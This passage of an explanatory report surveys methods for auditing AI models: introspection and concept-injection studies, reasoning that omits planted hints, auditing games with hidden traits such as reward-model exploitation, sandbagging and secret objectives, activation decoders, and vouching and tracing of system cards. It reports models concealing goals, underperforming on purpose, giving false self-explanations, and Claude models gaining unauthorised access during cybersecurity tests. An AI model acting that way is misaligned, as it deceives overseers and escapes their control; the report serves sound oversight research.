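The wording of the question mattered too. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of runs with an injection and 20% of runs without one. Only two of the 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. An audit in which the auditor does not know what might be wrong with the model is more like this test than the main experiment.

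### Detecting a change and naming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models detected an injection more often than they named the right concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 1% to 14%. Llama detected an injection in 4% to 32% and named the right concept in 1% to 13%.

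The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the added concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while correct ones often came later. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models first detect that something is unusual and then work out, or make up, what it is.

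A "yes" from these models was also more informative than a "no". Suppose 100 of 200 runs contain an injection, and Qwen detects 54% of the injections, its rate at the best layer, with no false alarms. It would answer "no" 146 times, and 46 of those answers (32%) would be wrong. A "yes" could also be wrong, because although Qwen gave no false alarms in the experiment, there were only 30 control runs, and its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

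Injection can also make a model more inclined to say "yes" whatever the question. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it claimed in 29% of runs to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about injections into itself, so Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of introspection at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen said "yes" as often when asked about injections into a different model as when asked about itself.

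In a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, this bias towards "yes" explained the whole result. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that the model seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97% accuracy. But the same injections pushed its answers towards "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift, so the objection does not automatically apply to the Claude results.

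Hahami and colleagues then gave the model a task it could not solve just by tending to answer "yes". They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked which one. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when they injected the concept in the early layers.

### How a change becomes a report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Google's Gemma 3 27B that produce the report. In the later layers they found "gates", patterns of activity that favour the answer "no" by default. Earlier layers contain very many "evidence carriers", each of which responds to its own kind of unusual activity and weakens the gates. If the gates weaken enough, the model's answer becomes "yes".

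Resetting the main gates to their normal activity during an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The rate at which the model correctly named the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports the view that detecting a change and naming it depend largely on different parts of the model.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a related division in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". One group of components affected whether the model reported a change, and one or two other groups helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group, the models often answered "none" even though the location information was still present in the components that helped select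 the position. A model can therefore wrongly deny a change even when it contains information about where the change was made.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of detection amounts to introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought, so both may only have been detecting that something was odd.

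Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an oddity still counts as introspection if an internal change caused the report and the model did not simply turn that change into words. Either way, the auditor learns only that something is unusual and still has to find the cause.

The location of a change may also be particularly easy to report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple statistical classifier to read from a model's activations which of nine sentences they had altered. Early in the training of the open model OLMo 3 32B, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of the main training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. The classifier did well above chance even on an untrained network with random weights. A model that can report such an easily detected change may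 still be unable to report its goals or reasons.

Controlling an internal state is a different ability from reporting one. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, and their activations moved towards the aquarium pattern. In the neurofeedback study by Aoki and colleagues, models had to raise a score while repeating one fixed sentence, and they showed no reliable control. In one test, the score measured how positive the model's activity was. That activity became more positive over the session even when the scores were random, so the rise was not evidence of control. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had earlier reported control, but their models could write new sentences, so a model that needed a "moral" internal state could get one by writing something kind.

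### Explanations that describe another method

A model's explanation of an answer can be false even when the answer is right. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The training text must contain many descriptions of that method, but it was not the one the researchers had observed.

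Lindsey also showed that an injection can change a model's account of its own intentions. Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread" where it made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had added the bread pattern to its earlier activations, it more often said the word was intentional and gave a reason. This is some evidence of introspection, since the model was evidently consulting its earlier internal state, but the reason was a confabulation because Lindsey had chosen the word.

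### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this text gives the real reasons for the answer, researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a wrong answer labelled as correct, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, and the written reasoning should mention the hint.

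A model's report often omits what influenced its answer. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that used six types of hint, reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, both from September 2026, cite this result. The study's models are now old, so the figure may not hold for current ones.

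Experiments from 2026 show the same behaviour in models that researchers trained themselves. *CRoS* (2026) describes a number puzzle on which all seven models switched from the correct answer, 1, to the hinted answer, 0. Most of them justified 0 without mentioning the hint.

Ordinary training can encourage models to follow hints without mentioning them. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), 75% of the hints in a set of arithmetic problems were correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Training that rewarded only correct answers made the model follow wrong hints much more often, but it still rarely mentioned them. Each of four changes to the training made the model disclose hints substantially more often.

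Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares two kinds of hint in eleven models. A simple hint states the answer, so the model can copy it without mentioning the hint. A complex hint gives a calculation that leads to the answer, so a model that uses it generally has to write out the steps. An auditor can therefore put somewhat more weight on the written steps of a long calculation than on a paragraph justifying a simple choice.

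### Checking an explanation by changing the prompt

Planted hints are artificial, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in responses to real user prompts and tests possible causes. In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 runs, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the system renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. The original names had misled the model, since the function does not treat its first input as a maximum.

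A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars. The researchers also tried three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled concepts. An AI agent with these tools predicted the effect of an edit no better than an agent that had only read the conversation. For now, editing the prompt and rerunning the model is a more reliable way to check the model's explanation than using these tools.

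The same method would work on the invented hiring tool. Suppose its model's report gives a gap in employment as the reason for an applicant's low ranking. The auditor can make a copy of the CV without the gap and run each version 30 times. If the low ranking appears in 26 runs with the gap and 25 without it, the gap was probably not the deciding reason. It could still have contributed if a second fault in the CV was enough on its own to produce a low ranking, so the auditor should also test the two faults together.

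### Training models to explain their choices

Training can make self-explanations more accurate, at least when researchers know the right answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 fictional characters. "Macbeth", for example, was always choosing between two flats. The researchers had given each character random weights, from −100 to +100, for five features such as ceiling height. The character preferred the option with the higher total:

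score = weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight 5 × feature 5

The models saw 50 choices for each character and never the weights. In separate sessions, the researchers estimated the weights from each model's new choices and asked it how heavily it was weighing each feature. They then calculated the correlation between the two:

| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the characters' preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
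| After learning them from choices alone | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The weights were random, so common sense about what buyers want could not produce the correct answers. The models also could not infer their weights from earlier choices, because they never chose and reported in the same session. Plunkett and colleagues found that the training also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the variation in the weights unexplained (1 − 0.75²), so an individual report could be badly wrong.

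Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the setup with open models and never trained them on reports. Doing the task well evidently did not guarantee that a model would accurately report how it did it. Partway through training, Qwen3-32B's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

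To look for an internal sign of accurate reporting, the team then measured how much each trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, and how similar the two sets of contributions were. Average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. Accurate reports seem to draw on the same internal information as the choices, as Lindsey's grounding criterion requires.

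A test like this could eventually help an auditor who cannot independently check a report's content. But Atkinson and colleagues built all the accurate models on the later version of Qwen and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so the measure may reflect some other difference between the versions.

Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour improved on new kinds of prompts, while training them to explain the behaviour in ordinary language had weaker, mixed results. They also cite Hase and Potts (2026), whose training method gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions. If a developer claims to have trained its model to explain itself, the auditor therefore needs evidence that the training works on the kind of question they intend to ask.

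### When training supplies the answer

Training on self-reports can also determine their content. If a developer rewards a model for answering that it has no hidden goals, the model will learn to give that answer whether or not it is true. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 have generated text that raises this concern about their own answers. That text is itself a self-report that training could have produced, so it adds little evidence to the argument, which is sound without it.

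Plunkett's team avoided the problem by choosing the weights themselves, so they could reward correct reports and test the models on characters whose weights had not appeared in the report training. A developer has no known correct answers about the goals its model has acquired, so it can reward only the answer it expects or prefers. Geiping therefore trains models only on internal facts that a program can verify, and argues that the correct answers must come from the current version of the model. Training changes the model, so answers recorded earlier may no longer be true.

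Some evidence suggests that ordinary training affects what models report about themselves. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny having thoughts when developers train them to refuse certain requests. When they removed the internal pattern associated with refusal from Gemma, its detection rate at a moderate injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, they trained a small fixed addition to the model's activity, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used in that training, with no false alarms. The researchers think the addition mainly made the model more likely to report what it had already detected. The original model's denials were therefore partly a result of how its developer had trained it to talk about itself.

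Earlier stages of training also affect these reports. Before Gemma was trained to act as an assistant, it claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of runs, whether or not there was one. The open model OLMo could tell runs with an injection from runs without one only after a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Two versions of the same model can therefore differ in how reliable their self-reports are, and an auditor should not assume that test results for one version apply to the next.

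### Asking about goals, reasons or training

These experiments offer the least support for asking a model about its goals. The detection researchers have measured seems to depend on something being out of place. A goal acquired in training would be present in every conversation, so the model probably wouldn't register it as unusual. If the developer has also trained the model to answer questions about its goals, its answer may reflect that training more than the goals themselves. An auditor should therefore not count a denial as evidence that a hidden goal is absent.

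Questions about reasons are more useful because an auditor can often test the answer. If a model says it rejected a CV because of the employment gap, the auditor can remove the gap and see whether the decision changes. An answer such as "I considered the application as a whole" leaves almost nothing to test, so the auditor should ask which single change to the CV would have altered the decision.

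The developer's records are better evidence about training than the model's own reports. Models can sometimes describe habits learned from examples, but that does not mean they can list the documents they learned from. If a technical file says that the training data contained no CVs from applicants under 18, the auditor needs to search the data. The model's agreement adds almost no evidence, particularly if it has read the file.

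## Whether questioning a model helps auditors find a planted fault

Researchers can measure how well questioning works with an exercise they call an auditing game. They train a model to have a particular trait and not to reveal it unprompted. Auditors who do not know the trait then investigate the model and say what they think it is. Since the researchers know the trait, they can count how often the auditors identify it.

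A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because auditors who accuse every model will catch every faulty one. A good auditing game therefore includes some models with no planted fault, but most of the games below do not.

### Two games with human auditors

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the hidden aim. The 2025 study's methods included having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and letting it continue plain text outside a chat. A model that conceals something when answering as an assistant may reveal it in these formats. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 19% and 99%.

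The UK AI Security Institute made its game harder by including harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which were sandbagging, or scoring below their real ability on some tests. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring activations, the auditors had identified one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. They made these errors mainly because they relied too much on transcripts and prompts.

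The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have got by labelling every model as sandbagging.

Training on a single correct worked answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who only needs to know what a model can do, because the restored score shows that. The researchers warn, however, that their artificially limited models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms without having been made to.

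### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

People cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. Their AuditBench has 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted traits. The traits include flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each trait in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the trait. They then trained each version not to admit its trait, using either a milder or a stronger method (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

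The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the trait, and an LLM judge counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each of the 13 set-ups 16 times on every model. The table gives the average success rate for some of these set-ups.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
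| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that has the target write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that has the target continue many plain texts | 58.0% |

The last three tools did much better than chat alone, but only when a helper model wrote the prompts. When the investigator used the same techniques without that help, its success rate was about 35%. It didn't try text continuation at all in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

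Chat alone was enough to find traits that appear in ordinary answers, such as flattery, but it worked badly for traits that depend on the subject or the user. In one set of models, auditors using only chat found scepticism towards AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool for reading the model's activations raised this to 14, and a helper model that wrote the first words of answers raised it to 15.

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the trait from documents and had milder training against admitting it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against admitting it. Text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding in over 80% of runs, probably because it prompted them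 to reproduce such documents. Real models are seldom trained on thousands of documents describing their own faults, so 58% is probably too optimistic for them.

These rates also say little about false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted trait, and a successful run can include nine wrong guesses.

None of the 13 set-ups searched the training data, so AuditBench cannot show whether a search would beat questioning. A search would not always work. For example, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built nine models that answered encoded harmful requests. The models' training data was either harmless or encrypted, so someone reading it might have found nothing wrong.

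### How much a denial is worth

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) measured how often 14 of the easier AuditBench models admitted their planted trait. On average, they admitted it in 4% of answers under the standard instructions, 7% under instructions that encouraged honesty, and 22% under instructions that pressed directly for disclosure. A model without a planted trait rarely gave a matching admission. For 12 of the 14 traits, its rate was at most 1.5%, even in the worst of 35 saved versions.

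Suppose an auditor has 100 models, half of them with a planted trait, and puts one direct question to each:

| Model's answer | Models with the trait | Models without it | Share with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 11 | 1 | 92% |
| Does not admit it | 39 | 49 | 44% |

An admission raises the chance that the model has the trait from 50% to 92%, but a denial lowers it only to 44%. Repeating the question helps less than it would if the answers were independent, because the same training affects every answer. The models with the stronger training admitted the trait in at most 1% of answers, so a denial from one of them is almost no evidence that it lacks the trait.

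The table makes admissions look more informative than they are, because the judge who scored them knew which trait to look for. When pressed to name a hidden goal, a model without one often invented an aim such as keeping users engaged. Such answers partly matched two of the planted traits, for which the false-admission rate reached 16.5%.

### Training models to admit hidden aims

If a model can describe its trait but has learned not to mention it, further training might make it more likely to disclose the trait. The methods here are meant to reveal aims and habits that the auditor does not yet suspect, unlike the confessions described earlier, which concern the task a model has just finished.

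In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right. The researchers then gave it four long tasks with a secret second aim. In one, it had to book travel for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though the flights cost far more. It was instructed to keep the aim confidential.

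They scored the model's answers about hidden aims with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden aims the model admits. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1 and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. The original model never admitted an aim and scored 0. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. They worked best when the first question was multiple-choice, because opening with "What is your secret objective?" produced more denials.

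The training carried over from factual mistakes to secret aims, which are quite different. But each aim was written in the instructions the model was reading, so the test measured whether the model would report the aim honestly rather than whether it knew itself. An auditor who could see those instructions would not need to ask. The admissions also concerned what the model had been told to do, which it did not always do. It completed the secret aim in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task.

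Shenoy and colleagues worked on traits that models acquire in training. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model and trained a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models unlike those it had learned from:

| Models tested | Result with the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench | The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs | 53% with the next-best tool |
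| A replica of the model from the 2025 Anthropic game | Admitted 16 of 52 planted biases | 2 of 52 without the adapter |
| The UK institute's sandbagging models | 33.0% of answers reported sandbagging | 15.8% for similar models that were not sandbagging |

Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text continuation, so the lead on AuditBench is smaller than it looks. The replica's biases served the aim of scoring well with the reward model, but that aim never appeared in its output. An auditor might infer it from a list of 16 biases if the list included few false ones.

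False reports are the adapter's main weakness. Shenoy and colleagues found that it often makes a model falsely report behaviours from the adapter's training set, especially if the model is the original one with nothing planted. In the sandbagging test, sandbagging models were about twice as likely as other models to report sandbagging. If an auditor had put the chance of sandbagging at 10%, one such report would raise it only to about 19%.

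The adapter also works much better on the kinds of behaviour it was trained on. In tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on seven kinds of behaviour correctly described new examples of those kinds in 64.4% of answers. On AuditBench traits, the rate levelled off at about 10%. A developer worried about a known type of fault could therefore train an adapter for it, but the adapter would probably work much less well on unfamiliar types.

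Prasanna and colleagues trained an ordinary copy of Llama to imitate an AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests, without training it on admissions, and then questioned the copy. It admitted the trait in 65% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 22% for the original. An auditor model that did not know the trait read three answers at a time and could name at least the trait's topic in 78% of attempts with the copy's answers and 38% with the original's. The 65% is the highest rate among many saved versions of each copy, while the 22% comes from a single test, but the researchers report that the result holds when the saved version is chosen in other ways. The gain was much smaller when they built the copy from a different, smaller base model.

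### Decoding activations into text

Another approach is to bypass the model's answer and read its activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe the procedure:

1. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations.
2. A program adds them to the oracle's own activations at marked positions in a question, such as "What is the secret word?"
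3. The oracle answers in ordinary language.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, but none comes from a model with a planted secret. In tests on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle still identified the word in 21% of cases. The best earlier tool for reading activations identified it in 4%.

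The oracle also answers when it has little evidence, because nobody trained it to express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that asking repeatedly helps filter out wrong answers. On a secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, they kept an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. In 100 cases, an auditor would get about 18 correct words and one wrong one, instead of 47 correct and 53 wrong.

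An oracle's "no" should be trusted as little as the model's own. Bauer and colleagues report that some oracles tend to answer "No" regardless of the question. On one test of whether a model was being sycophantic, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, although the probabilities it gave those answers distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases fairly well. An oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case auditors learn nothing they couldn't get from reading the transcript.

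A second kind of decoder, the natural language autoencoder, writes a free-form description of an activation. Another model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Anthropic has used this tool in audits before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that the tool revealed cases in which Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

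Bazzani and Mossing tested whether such descriptions contain things a model cannot report. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blog writer's age group, a book's period and an essayist's native language. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Opus 4.8 judged the text much more accurately than Qwen did, so a stronger model may need the decoder less. The descriptions also contained false claims. Brief extra training reduced these, but long training made the descriptions vague.

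Decoders therefore make different errors from those in the model's own answers, and so far they are not clearly more trustworthy. A model may deny a trait because it was trained to. An oracle has had no such training, but it readily invents details. In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 44% of runs with the best tool for reading activations, well below its success rate with the best prompting tools. If an oracle and the model's answer agree on a trait, that is better evidence than either alone, as long as the auditor recorded the activations before the model answered.

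### Whether planted traits resemble natural ones

Planted traits can make decoders look better than they are. When researchers train a model narrowly on one trait, related concepts often appear in its activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Unplanted behaviour usually leaves no such clue, which may explain why activation-reading tools gave no benefit in the prompt-editing study by Karvonen and colleagues. In that study, the cause of the behaviour was usually a feature of the prompt. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in 0.6% of cases.

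Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make auditing tools look worse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models from *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models that follow planted decision rules. The models had lost about 14% of their original conversation score, and their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler training method, one activation-reading tool improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability.

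These two effects work in opposite directions, so no simple correction can convert a detection rate for planted traits into one for natural traits. Wang and colleagues also built more realistic cases, including a medical model that favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Again, an automated investigator's success at finding these biases varied with how well the model had kept its general abilities.

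An auditor who asks only general questions could also easily miss a planted quirk that rarely appears. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), models with planted quirks showed them in at most 1.0% of answers to general prompts.

Shenoy and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to natural traits. They compared traits planted after they had trained the adapter with the same traits already present in the model when they trained it. Correct reports made up 22% and 26% of answers for the traits planted afterward, but only 8% and 10% for those already present. A trait present from the start may be harder for a model to report, as the injection experiments also suggested.

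### When questions fail and other evidence succeeds

A model that fails to describe its planted trait when questioned may be unaware of the trait rather than hiding it. In the experiments by Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose according to planted preferences, but only the largest learned to describe them with any accuracy. Nobody had trained the others to conceal anything. Some AuditBench models also rarely described their trait even before the researchers trained them not to. An auditor usually cannot tell ignorance from concealment by asking again, but seldom needs to know which it is, because the trait affects users the same way in either case.

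*Pando* suggests that whether auditors need to go beyond questions depends on whether the model explains itself truthfully. Researchers trained 720 models, some of which explained their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, ordinary prompting matched or beat every tool for reading the model's internals. Auditors do not know in advance which kind of model they have, so they first have to test any explanation it gives against its behaviour.

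The investigator rarely found the AuditBench trait of praising only Anthropic staff by chatting with the target, but it usually found the trait when it had other evidence to follow up. When a helper model had the target write user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then presented itself as staff from different AI companies and compared the replies. It identified the trait in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

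An investigator can misread an accurate description or be misled by a false confession. One model became more and more excitable during a conversation, and the Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigator took it for flattery. Models whose activations the researchers had shifted towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those.

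An auditor should therefore treat admissions and decoder outputs as suggestions for what behaviour to test. Suppose the model in the invented hiring tool says it ignores age, but ranks CVs lower when the auditor changes only the date of birth. The auditor should report the difference in ranking as the finding and the denial as a false self-report. They should then test the model's answers about sex or nationality in the same way, however confident those answers sound.

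## Audit procedures for finding errors and omissions

Vouching means checking a document's statements against the records to find false ones. Tracing means checking whether items in the records appear in the document, to find omissions. Financial auditors use both. They may discover that a sale never happened by following it from the accounts back to its paperwork, or discover a debt that nobody entered by following a supplier's bill forward to the accounts.

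### One claim checked in both directions

Suppose an invented system card contains the sentence "The model refused 98% of 500 requests to write malware." To vouch it, the auditor would:

1. Find the log of the test run and confirm that it shows 490 refusals out of 500.
2. Compare the model version in the log with the released one, because a result from an earlier version may be out of date.
3. Read a random sample of the answers. If the model apologised and then supplied the code, the scoring program should not have counted a refusal.
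4. Check that the requests really were for malware and that the test used the same settings as the product.

The claim passes all four checks. To trace, the auditor puts the card aside and asks for a list of every test that the company started on this model. It includes four malware runs:

| Run | Set-up | Refusals | In the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A single request | 490 of 500 (98%) | Yes |
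| B | The same requests, each after a long ordinary conversation | 430 of 500 (86%) | No |
| C | The same requests, with the model working as a coding agent | 340 of 500 (68%) | No |
| D | A repeat of run C, stopped early | 22 of 40 (55%) | No |

The auditor should ask the company why it left out run D, since there may be a good reason, such as a server failure. Leaving out run C is more serious because customers will use the model as a coding agent, and the card's sentence would mislead them even though it is true.

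Reading the card more closely would not have revealed the omission. If a second company had performed only run A and published the same sentence, its card would be identical to the first company's. Any reader, human or machine, would have to reach the same verdict on both cards, even though only the first company left out results that it had. A careful reader might notice that neither card mentions coding agents and ask why, but could find the answer only in the companies' records.

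Tracing can't reveal an omission if the item is also missing from the list it starts from. If the team that wrote the card also prepares the list, the same runs may be missing from both. Records that other systems create automatically are safer, such as the log of jobs on the company's computers, the bills for computing time and the incident reports from staff. A test plan approved before the work began also helps, because the company has to explain any planned test that has no result.

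### A miscounted survey and a missing incident

METR's work with Anthropic provides a real example of each procedure. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about how the model was used. METR (2026), which had access to some non-public material, found that Anthropic's summary of the survey counted a missing answer to one question as a negative answer.

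METR also judged that the survey's responses were too few and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. An auditor can therefore find that a conclusion is probably right even though the document does not establish it. Both findings belong in the audit report, because another conclusion with equally weak support may be wrong.

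In the second example, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Nobody could have found it by reading the July statement, and rechecking the listed transcripts would not have helped either, because the fault seems to have been in the list itself.

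Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan checked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the same four is a weak test of the search, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance (0.5^4) of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it started.

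### Estimating how many errors remain

An auditor who cannot check every statement can check a random sample. If 5% of a card's claims were false, the probability of drawing 59 correct ones in a row would be:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

That is just under 0.05. So if 59 randomly chosen claims contain no error, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. In a card with 400 claims, this still leaves room for as many as 19 false ones. Lower limits need much larger samples:

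| Error rate to rule out | Claims to check, all correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If one of the 59 claims is false, the upper limit rises to about 7.8%. An auditor who wants to keep the limit below 5% even with one error needs a sample of at least 93 claims, and should choose that sample size in advance instead of adding claims until the result looks acceptable.

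The calculation assumes that the auditor draws claims at random from a complete list and never passes a false one. If the auditor overlooks 30% of false claims, a clean sample of 59 supports an upper limit of only about 7% on the share of claims that are false. The calculation also treats all claims as equally important. It is better to check every claim on which the card's main conclusions depend and sample the rest. Even a perfect result is no evidence that the card omits nothing, because a missing fact is not on the list of claims.

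A test with planted errors, like the one proposed above for Anthropic's reviews, can also show how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors (70%) and 21 real ones. If the reviewer also found 70% of the real errors, the estimated total is:

21 ÷ 0.70 = 30

About nine real errors therefore remain. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is often doubtful. A planted error might be a changed digit, while a real one might be a wrong description of how the test worked. If the reviewer found only half of the real errors, the total number of real errors would be 42 and 21 would remain. The estimate is also imprecise because only 20 errors were planted. Finding 14 of them is consistent with a true detection rate between about 46% and 88%, which puts the total number of real errors between about 24 and 46.

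Deleting recorded facts from the draft measures tracing in the same way, if the reviewer can access the records. Whoever alters the draft must keep a list of every change so that no planted error ends up in the published card.

The two-reviewer formula from the discussion of Anthropic's system cards needs no planted errors. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so may have found half of all errors:

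20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

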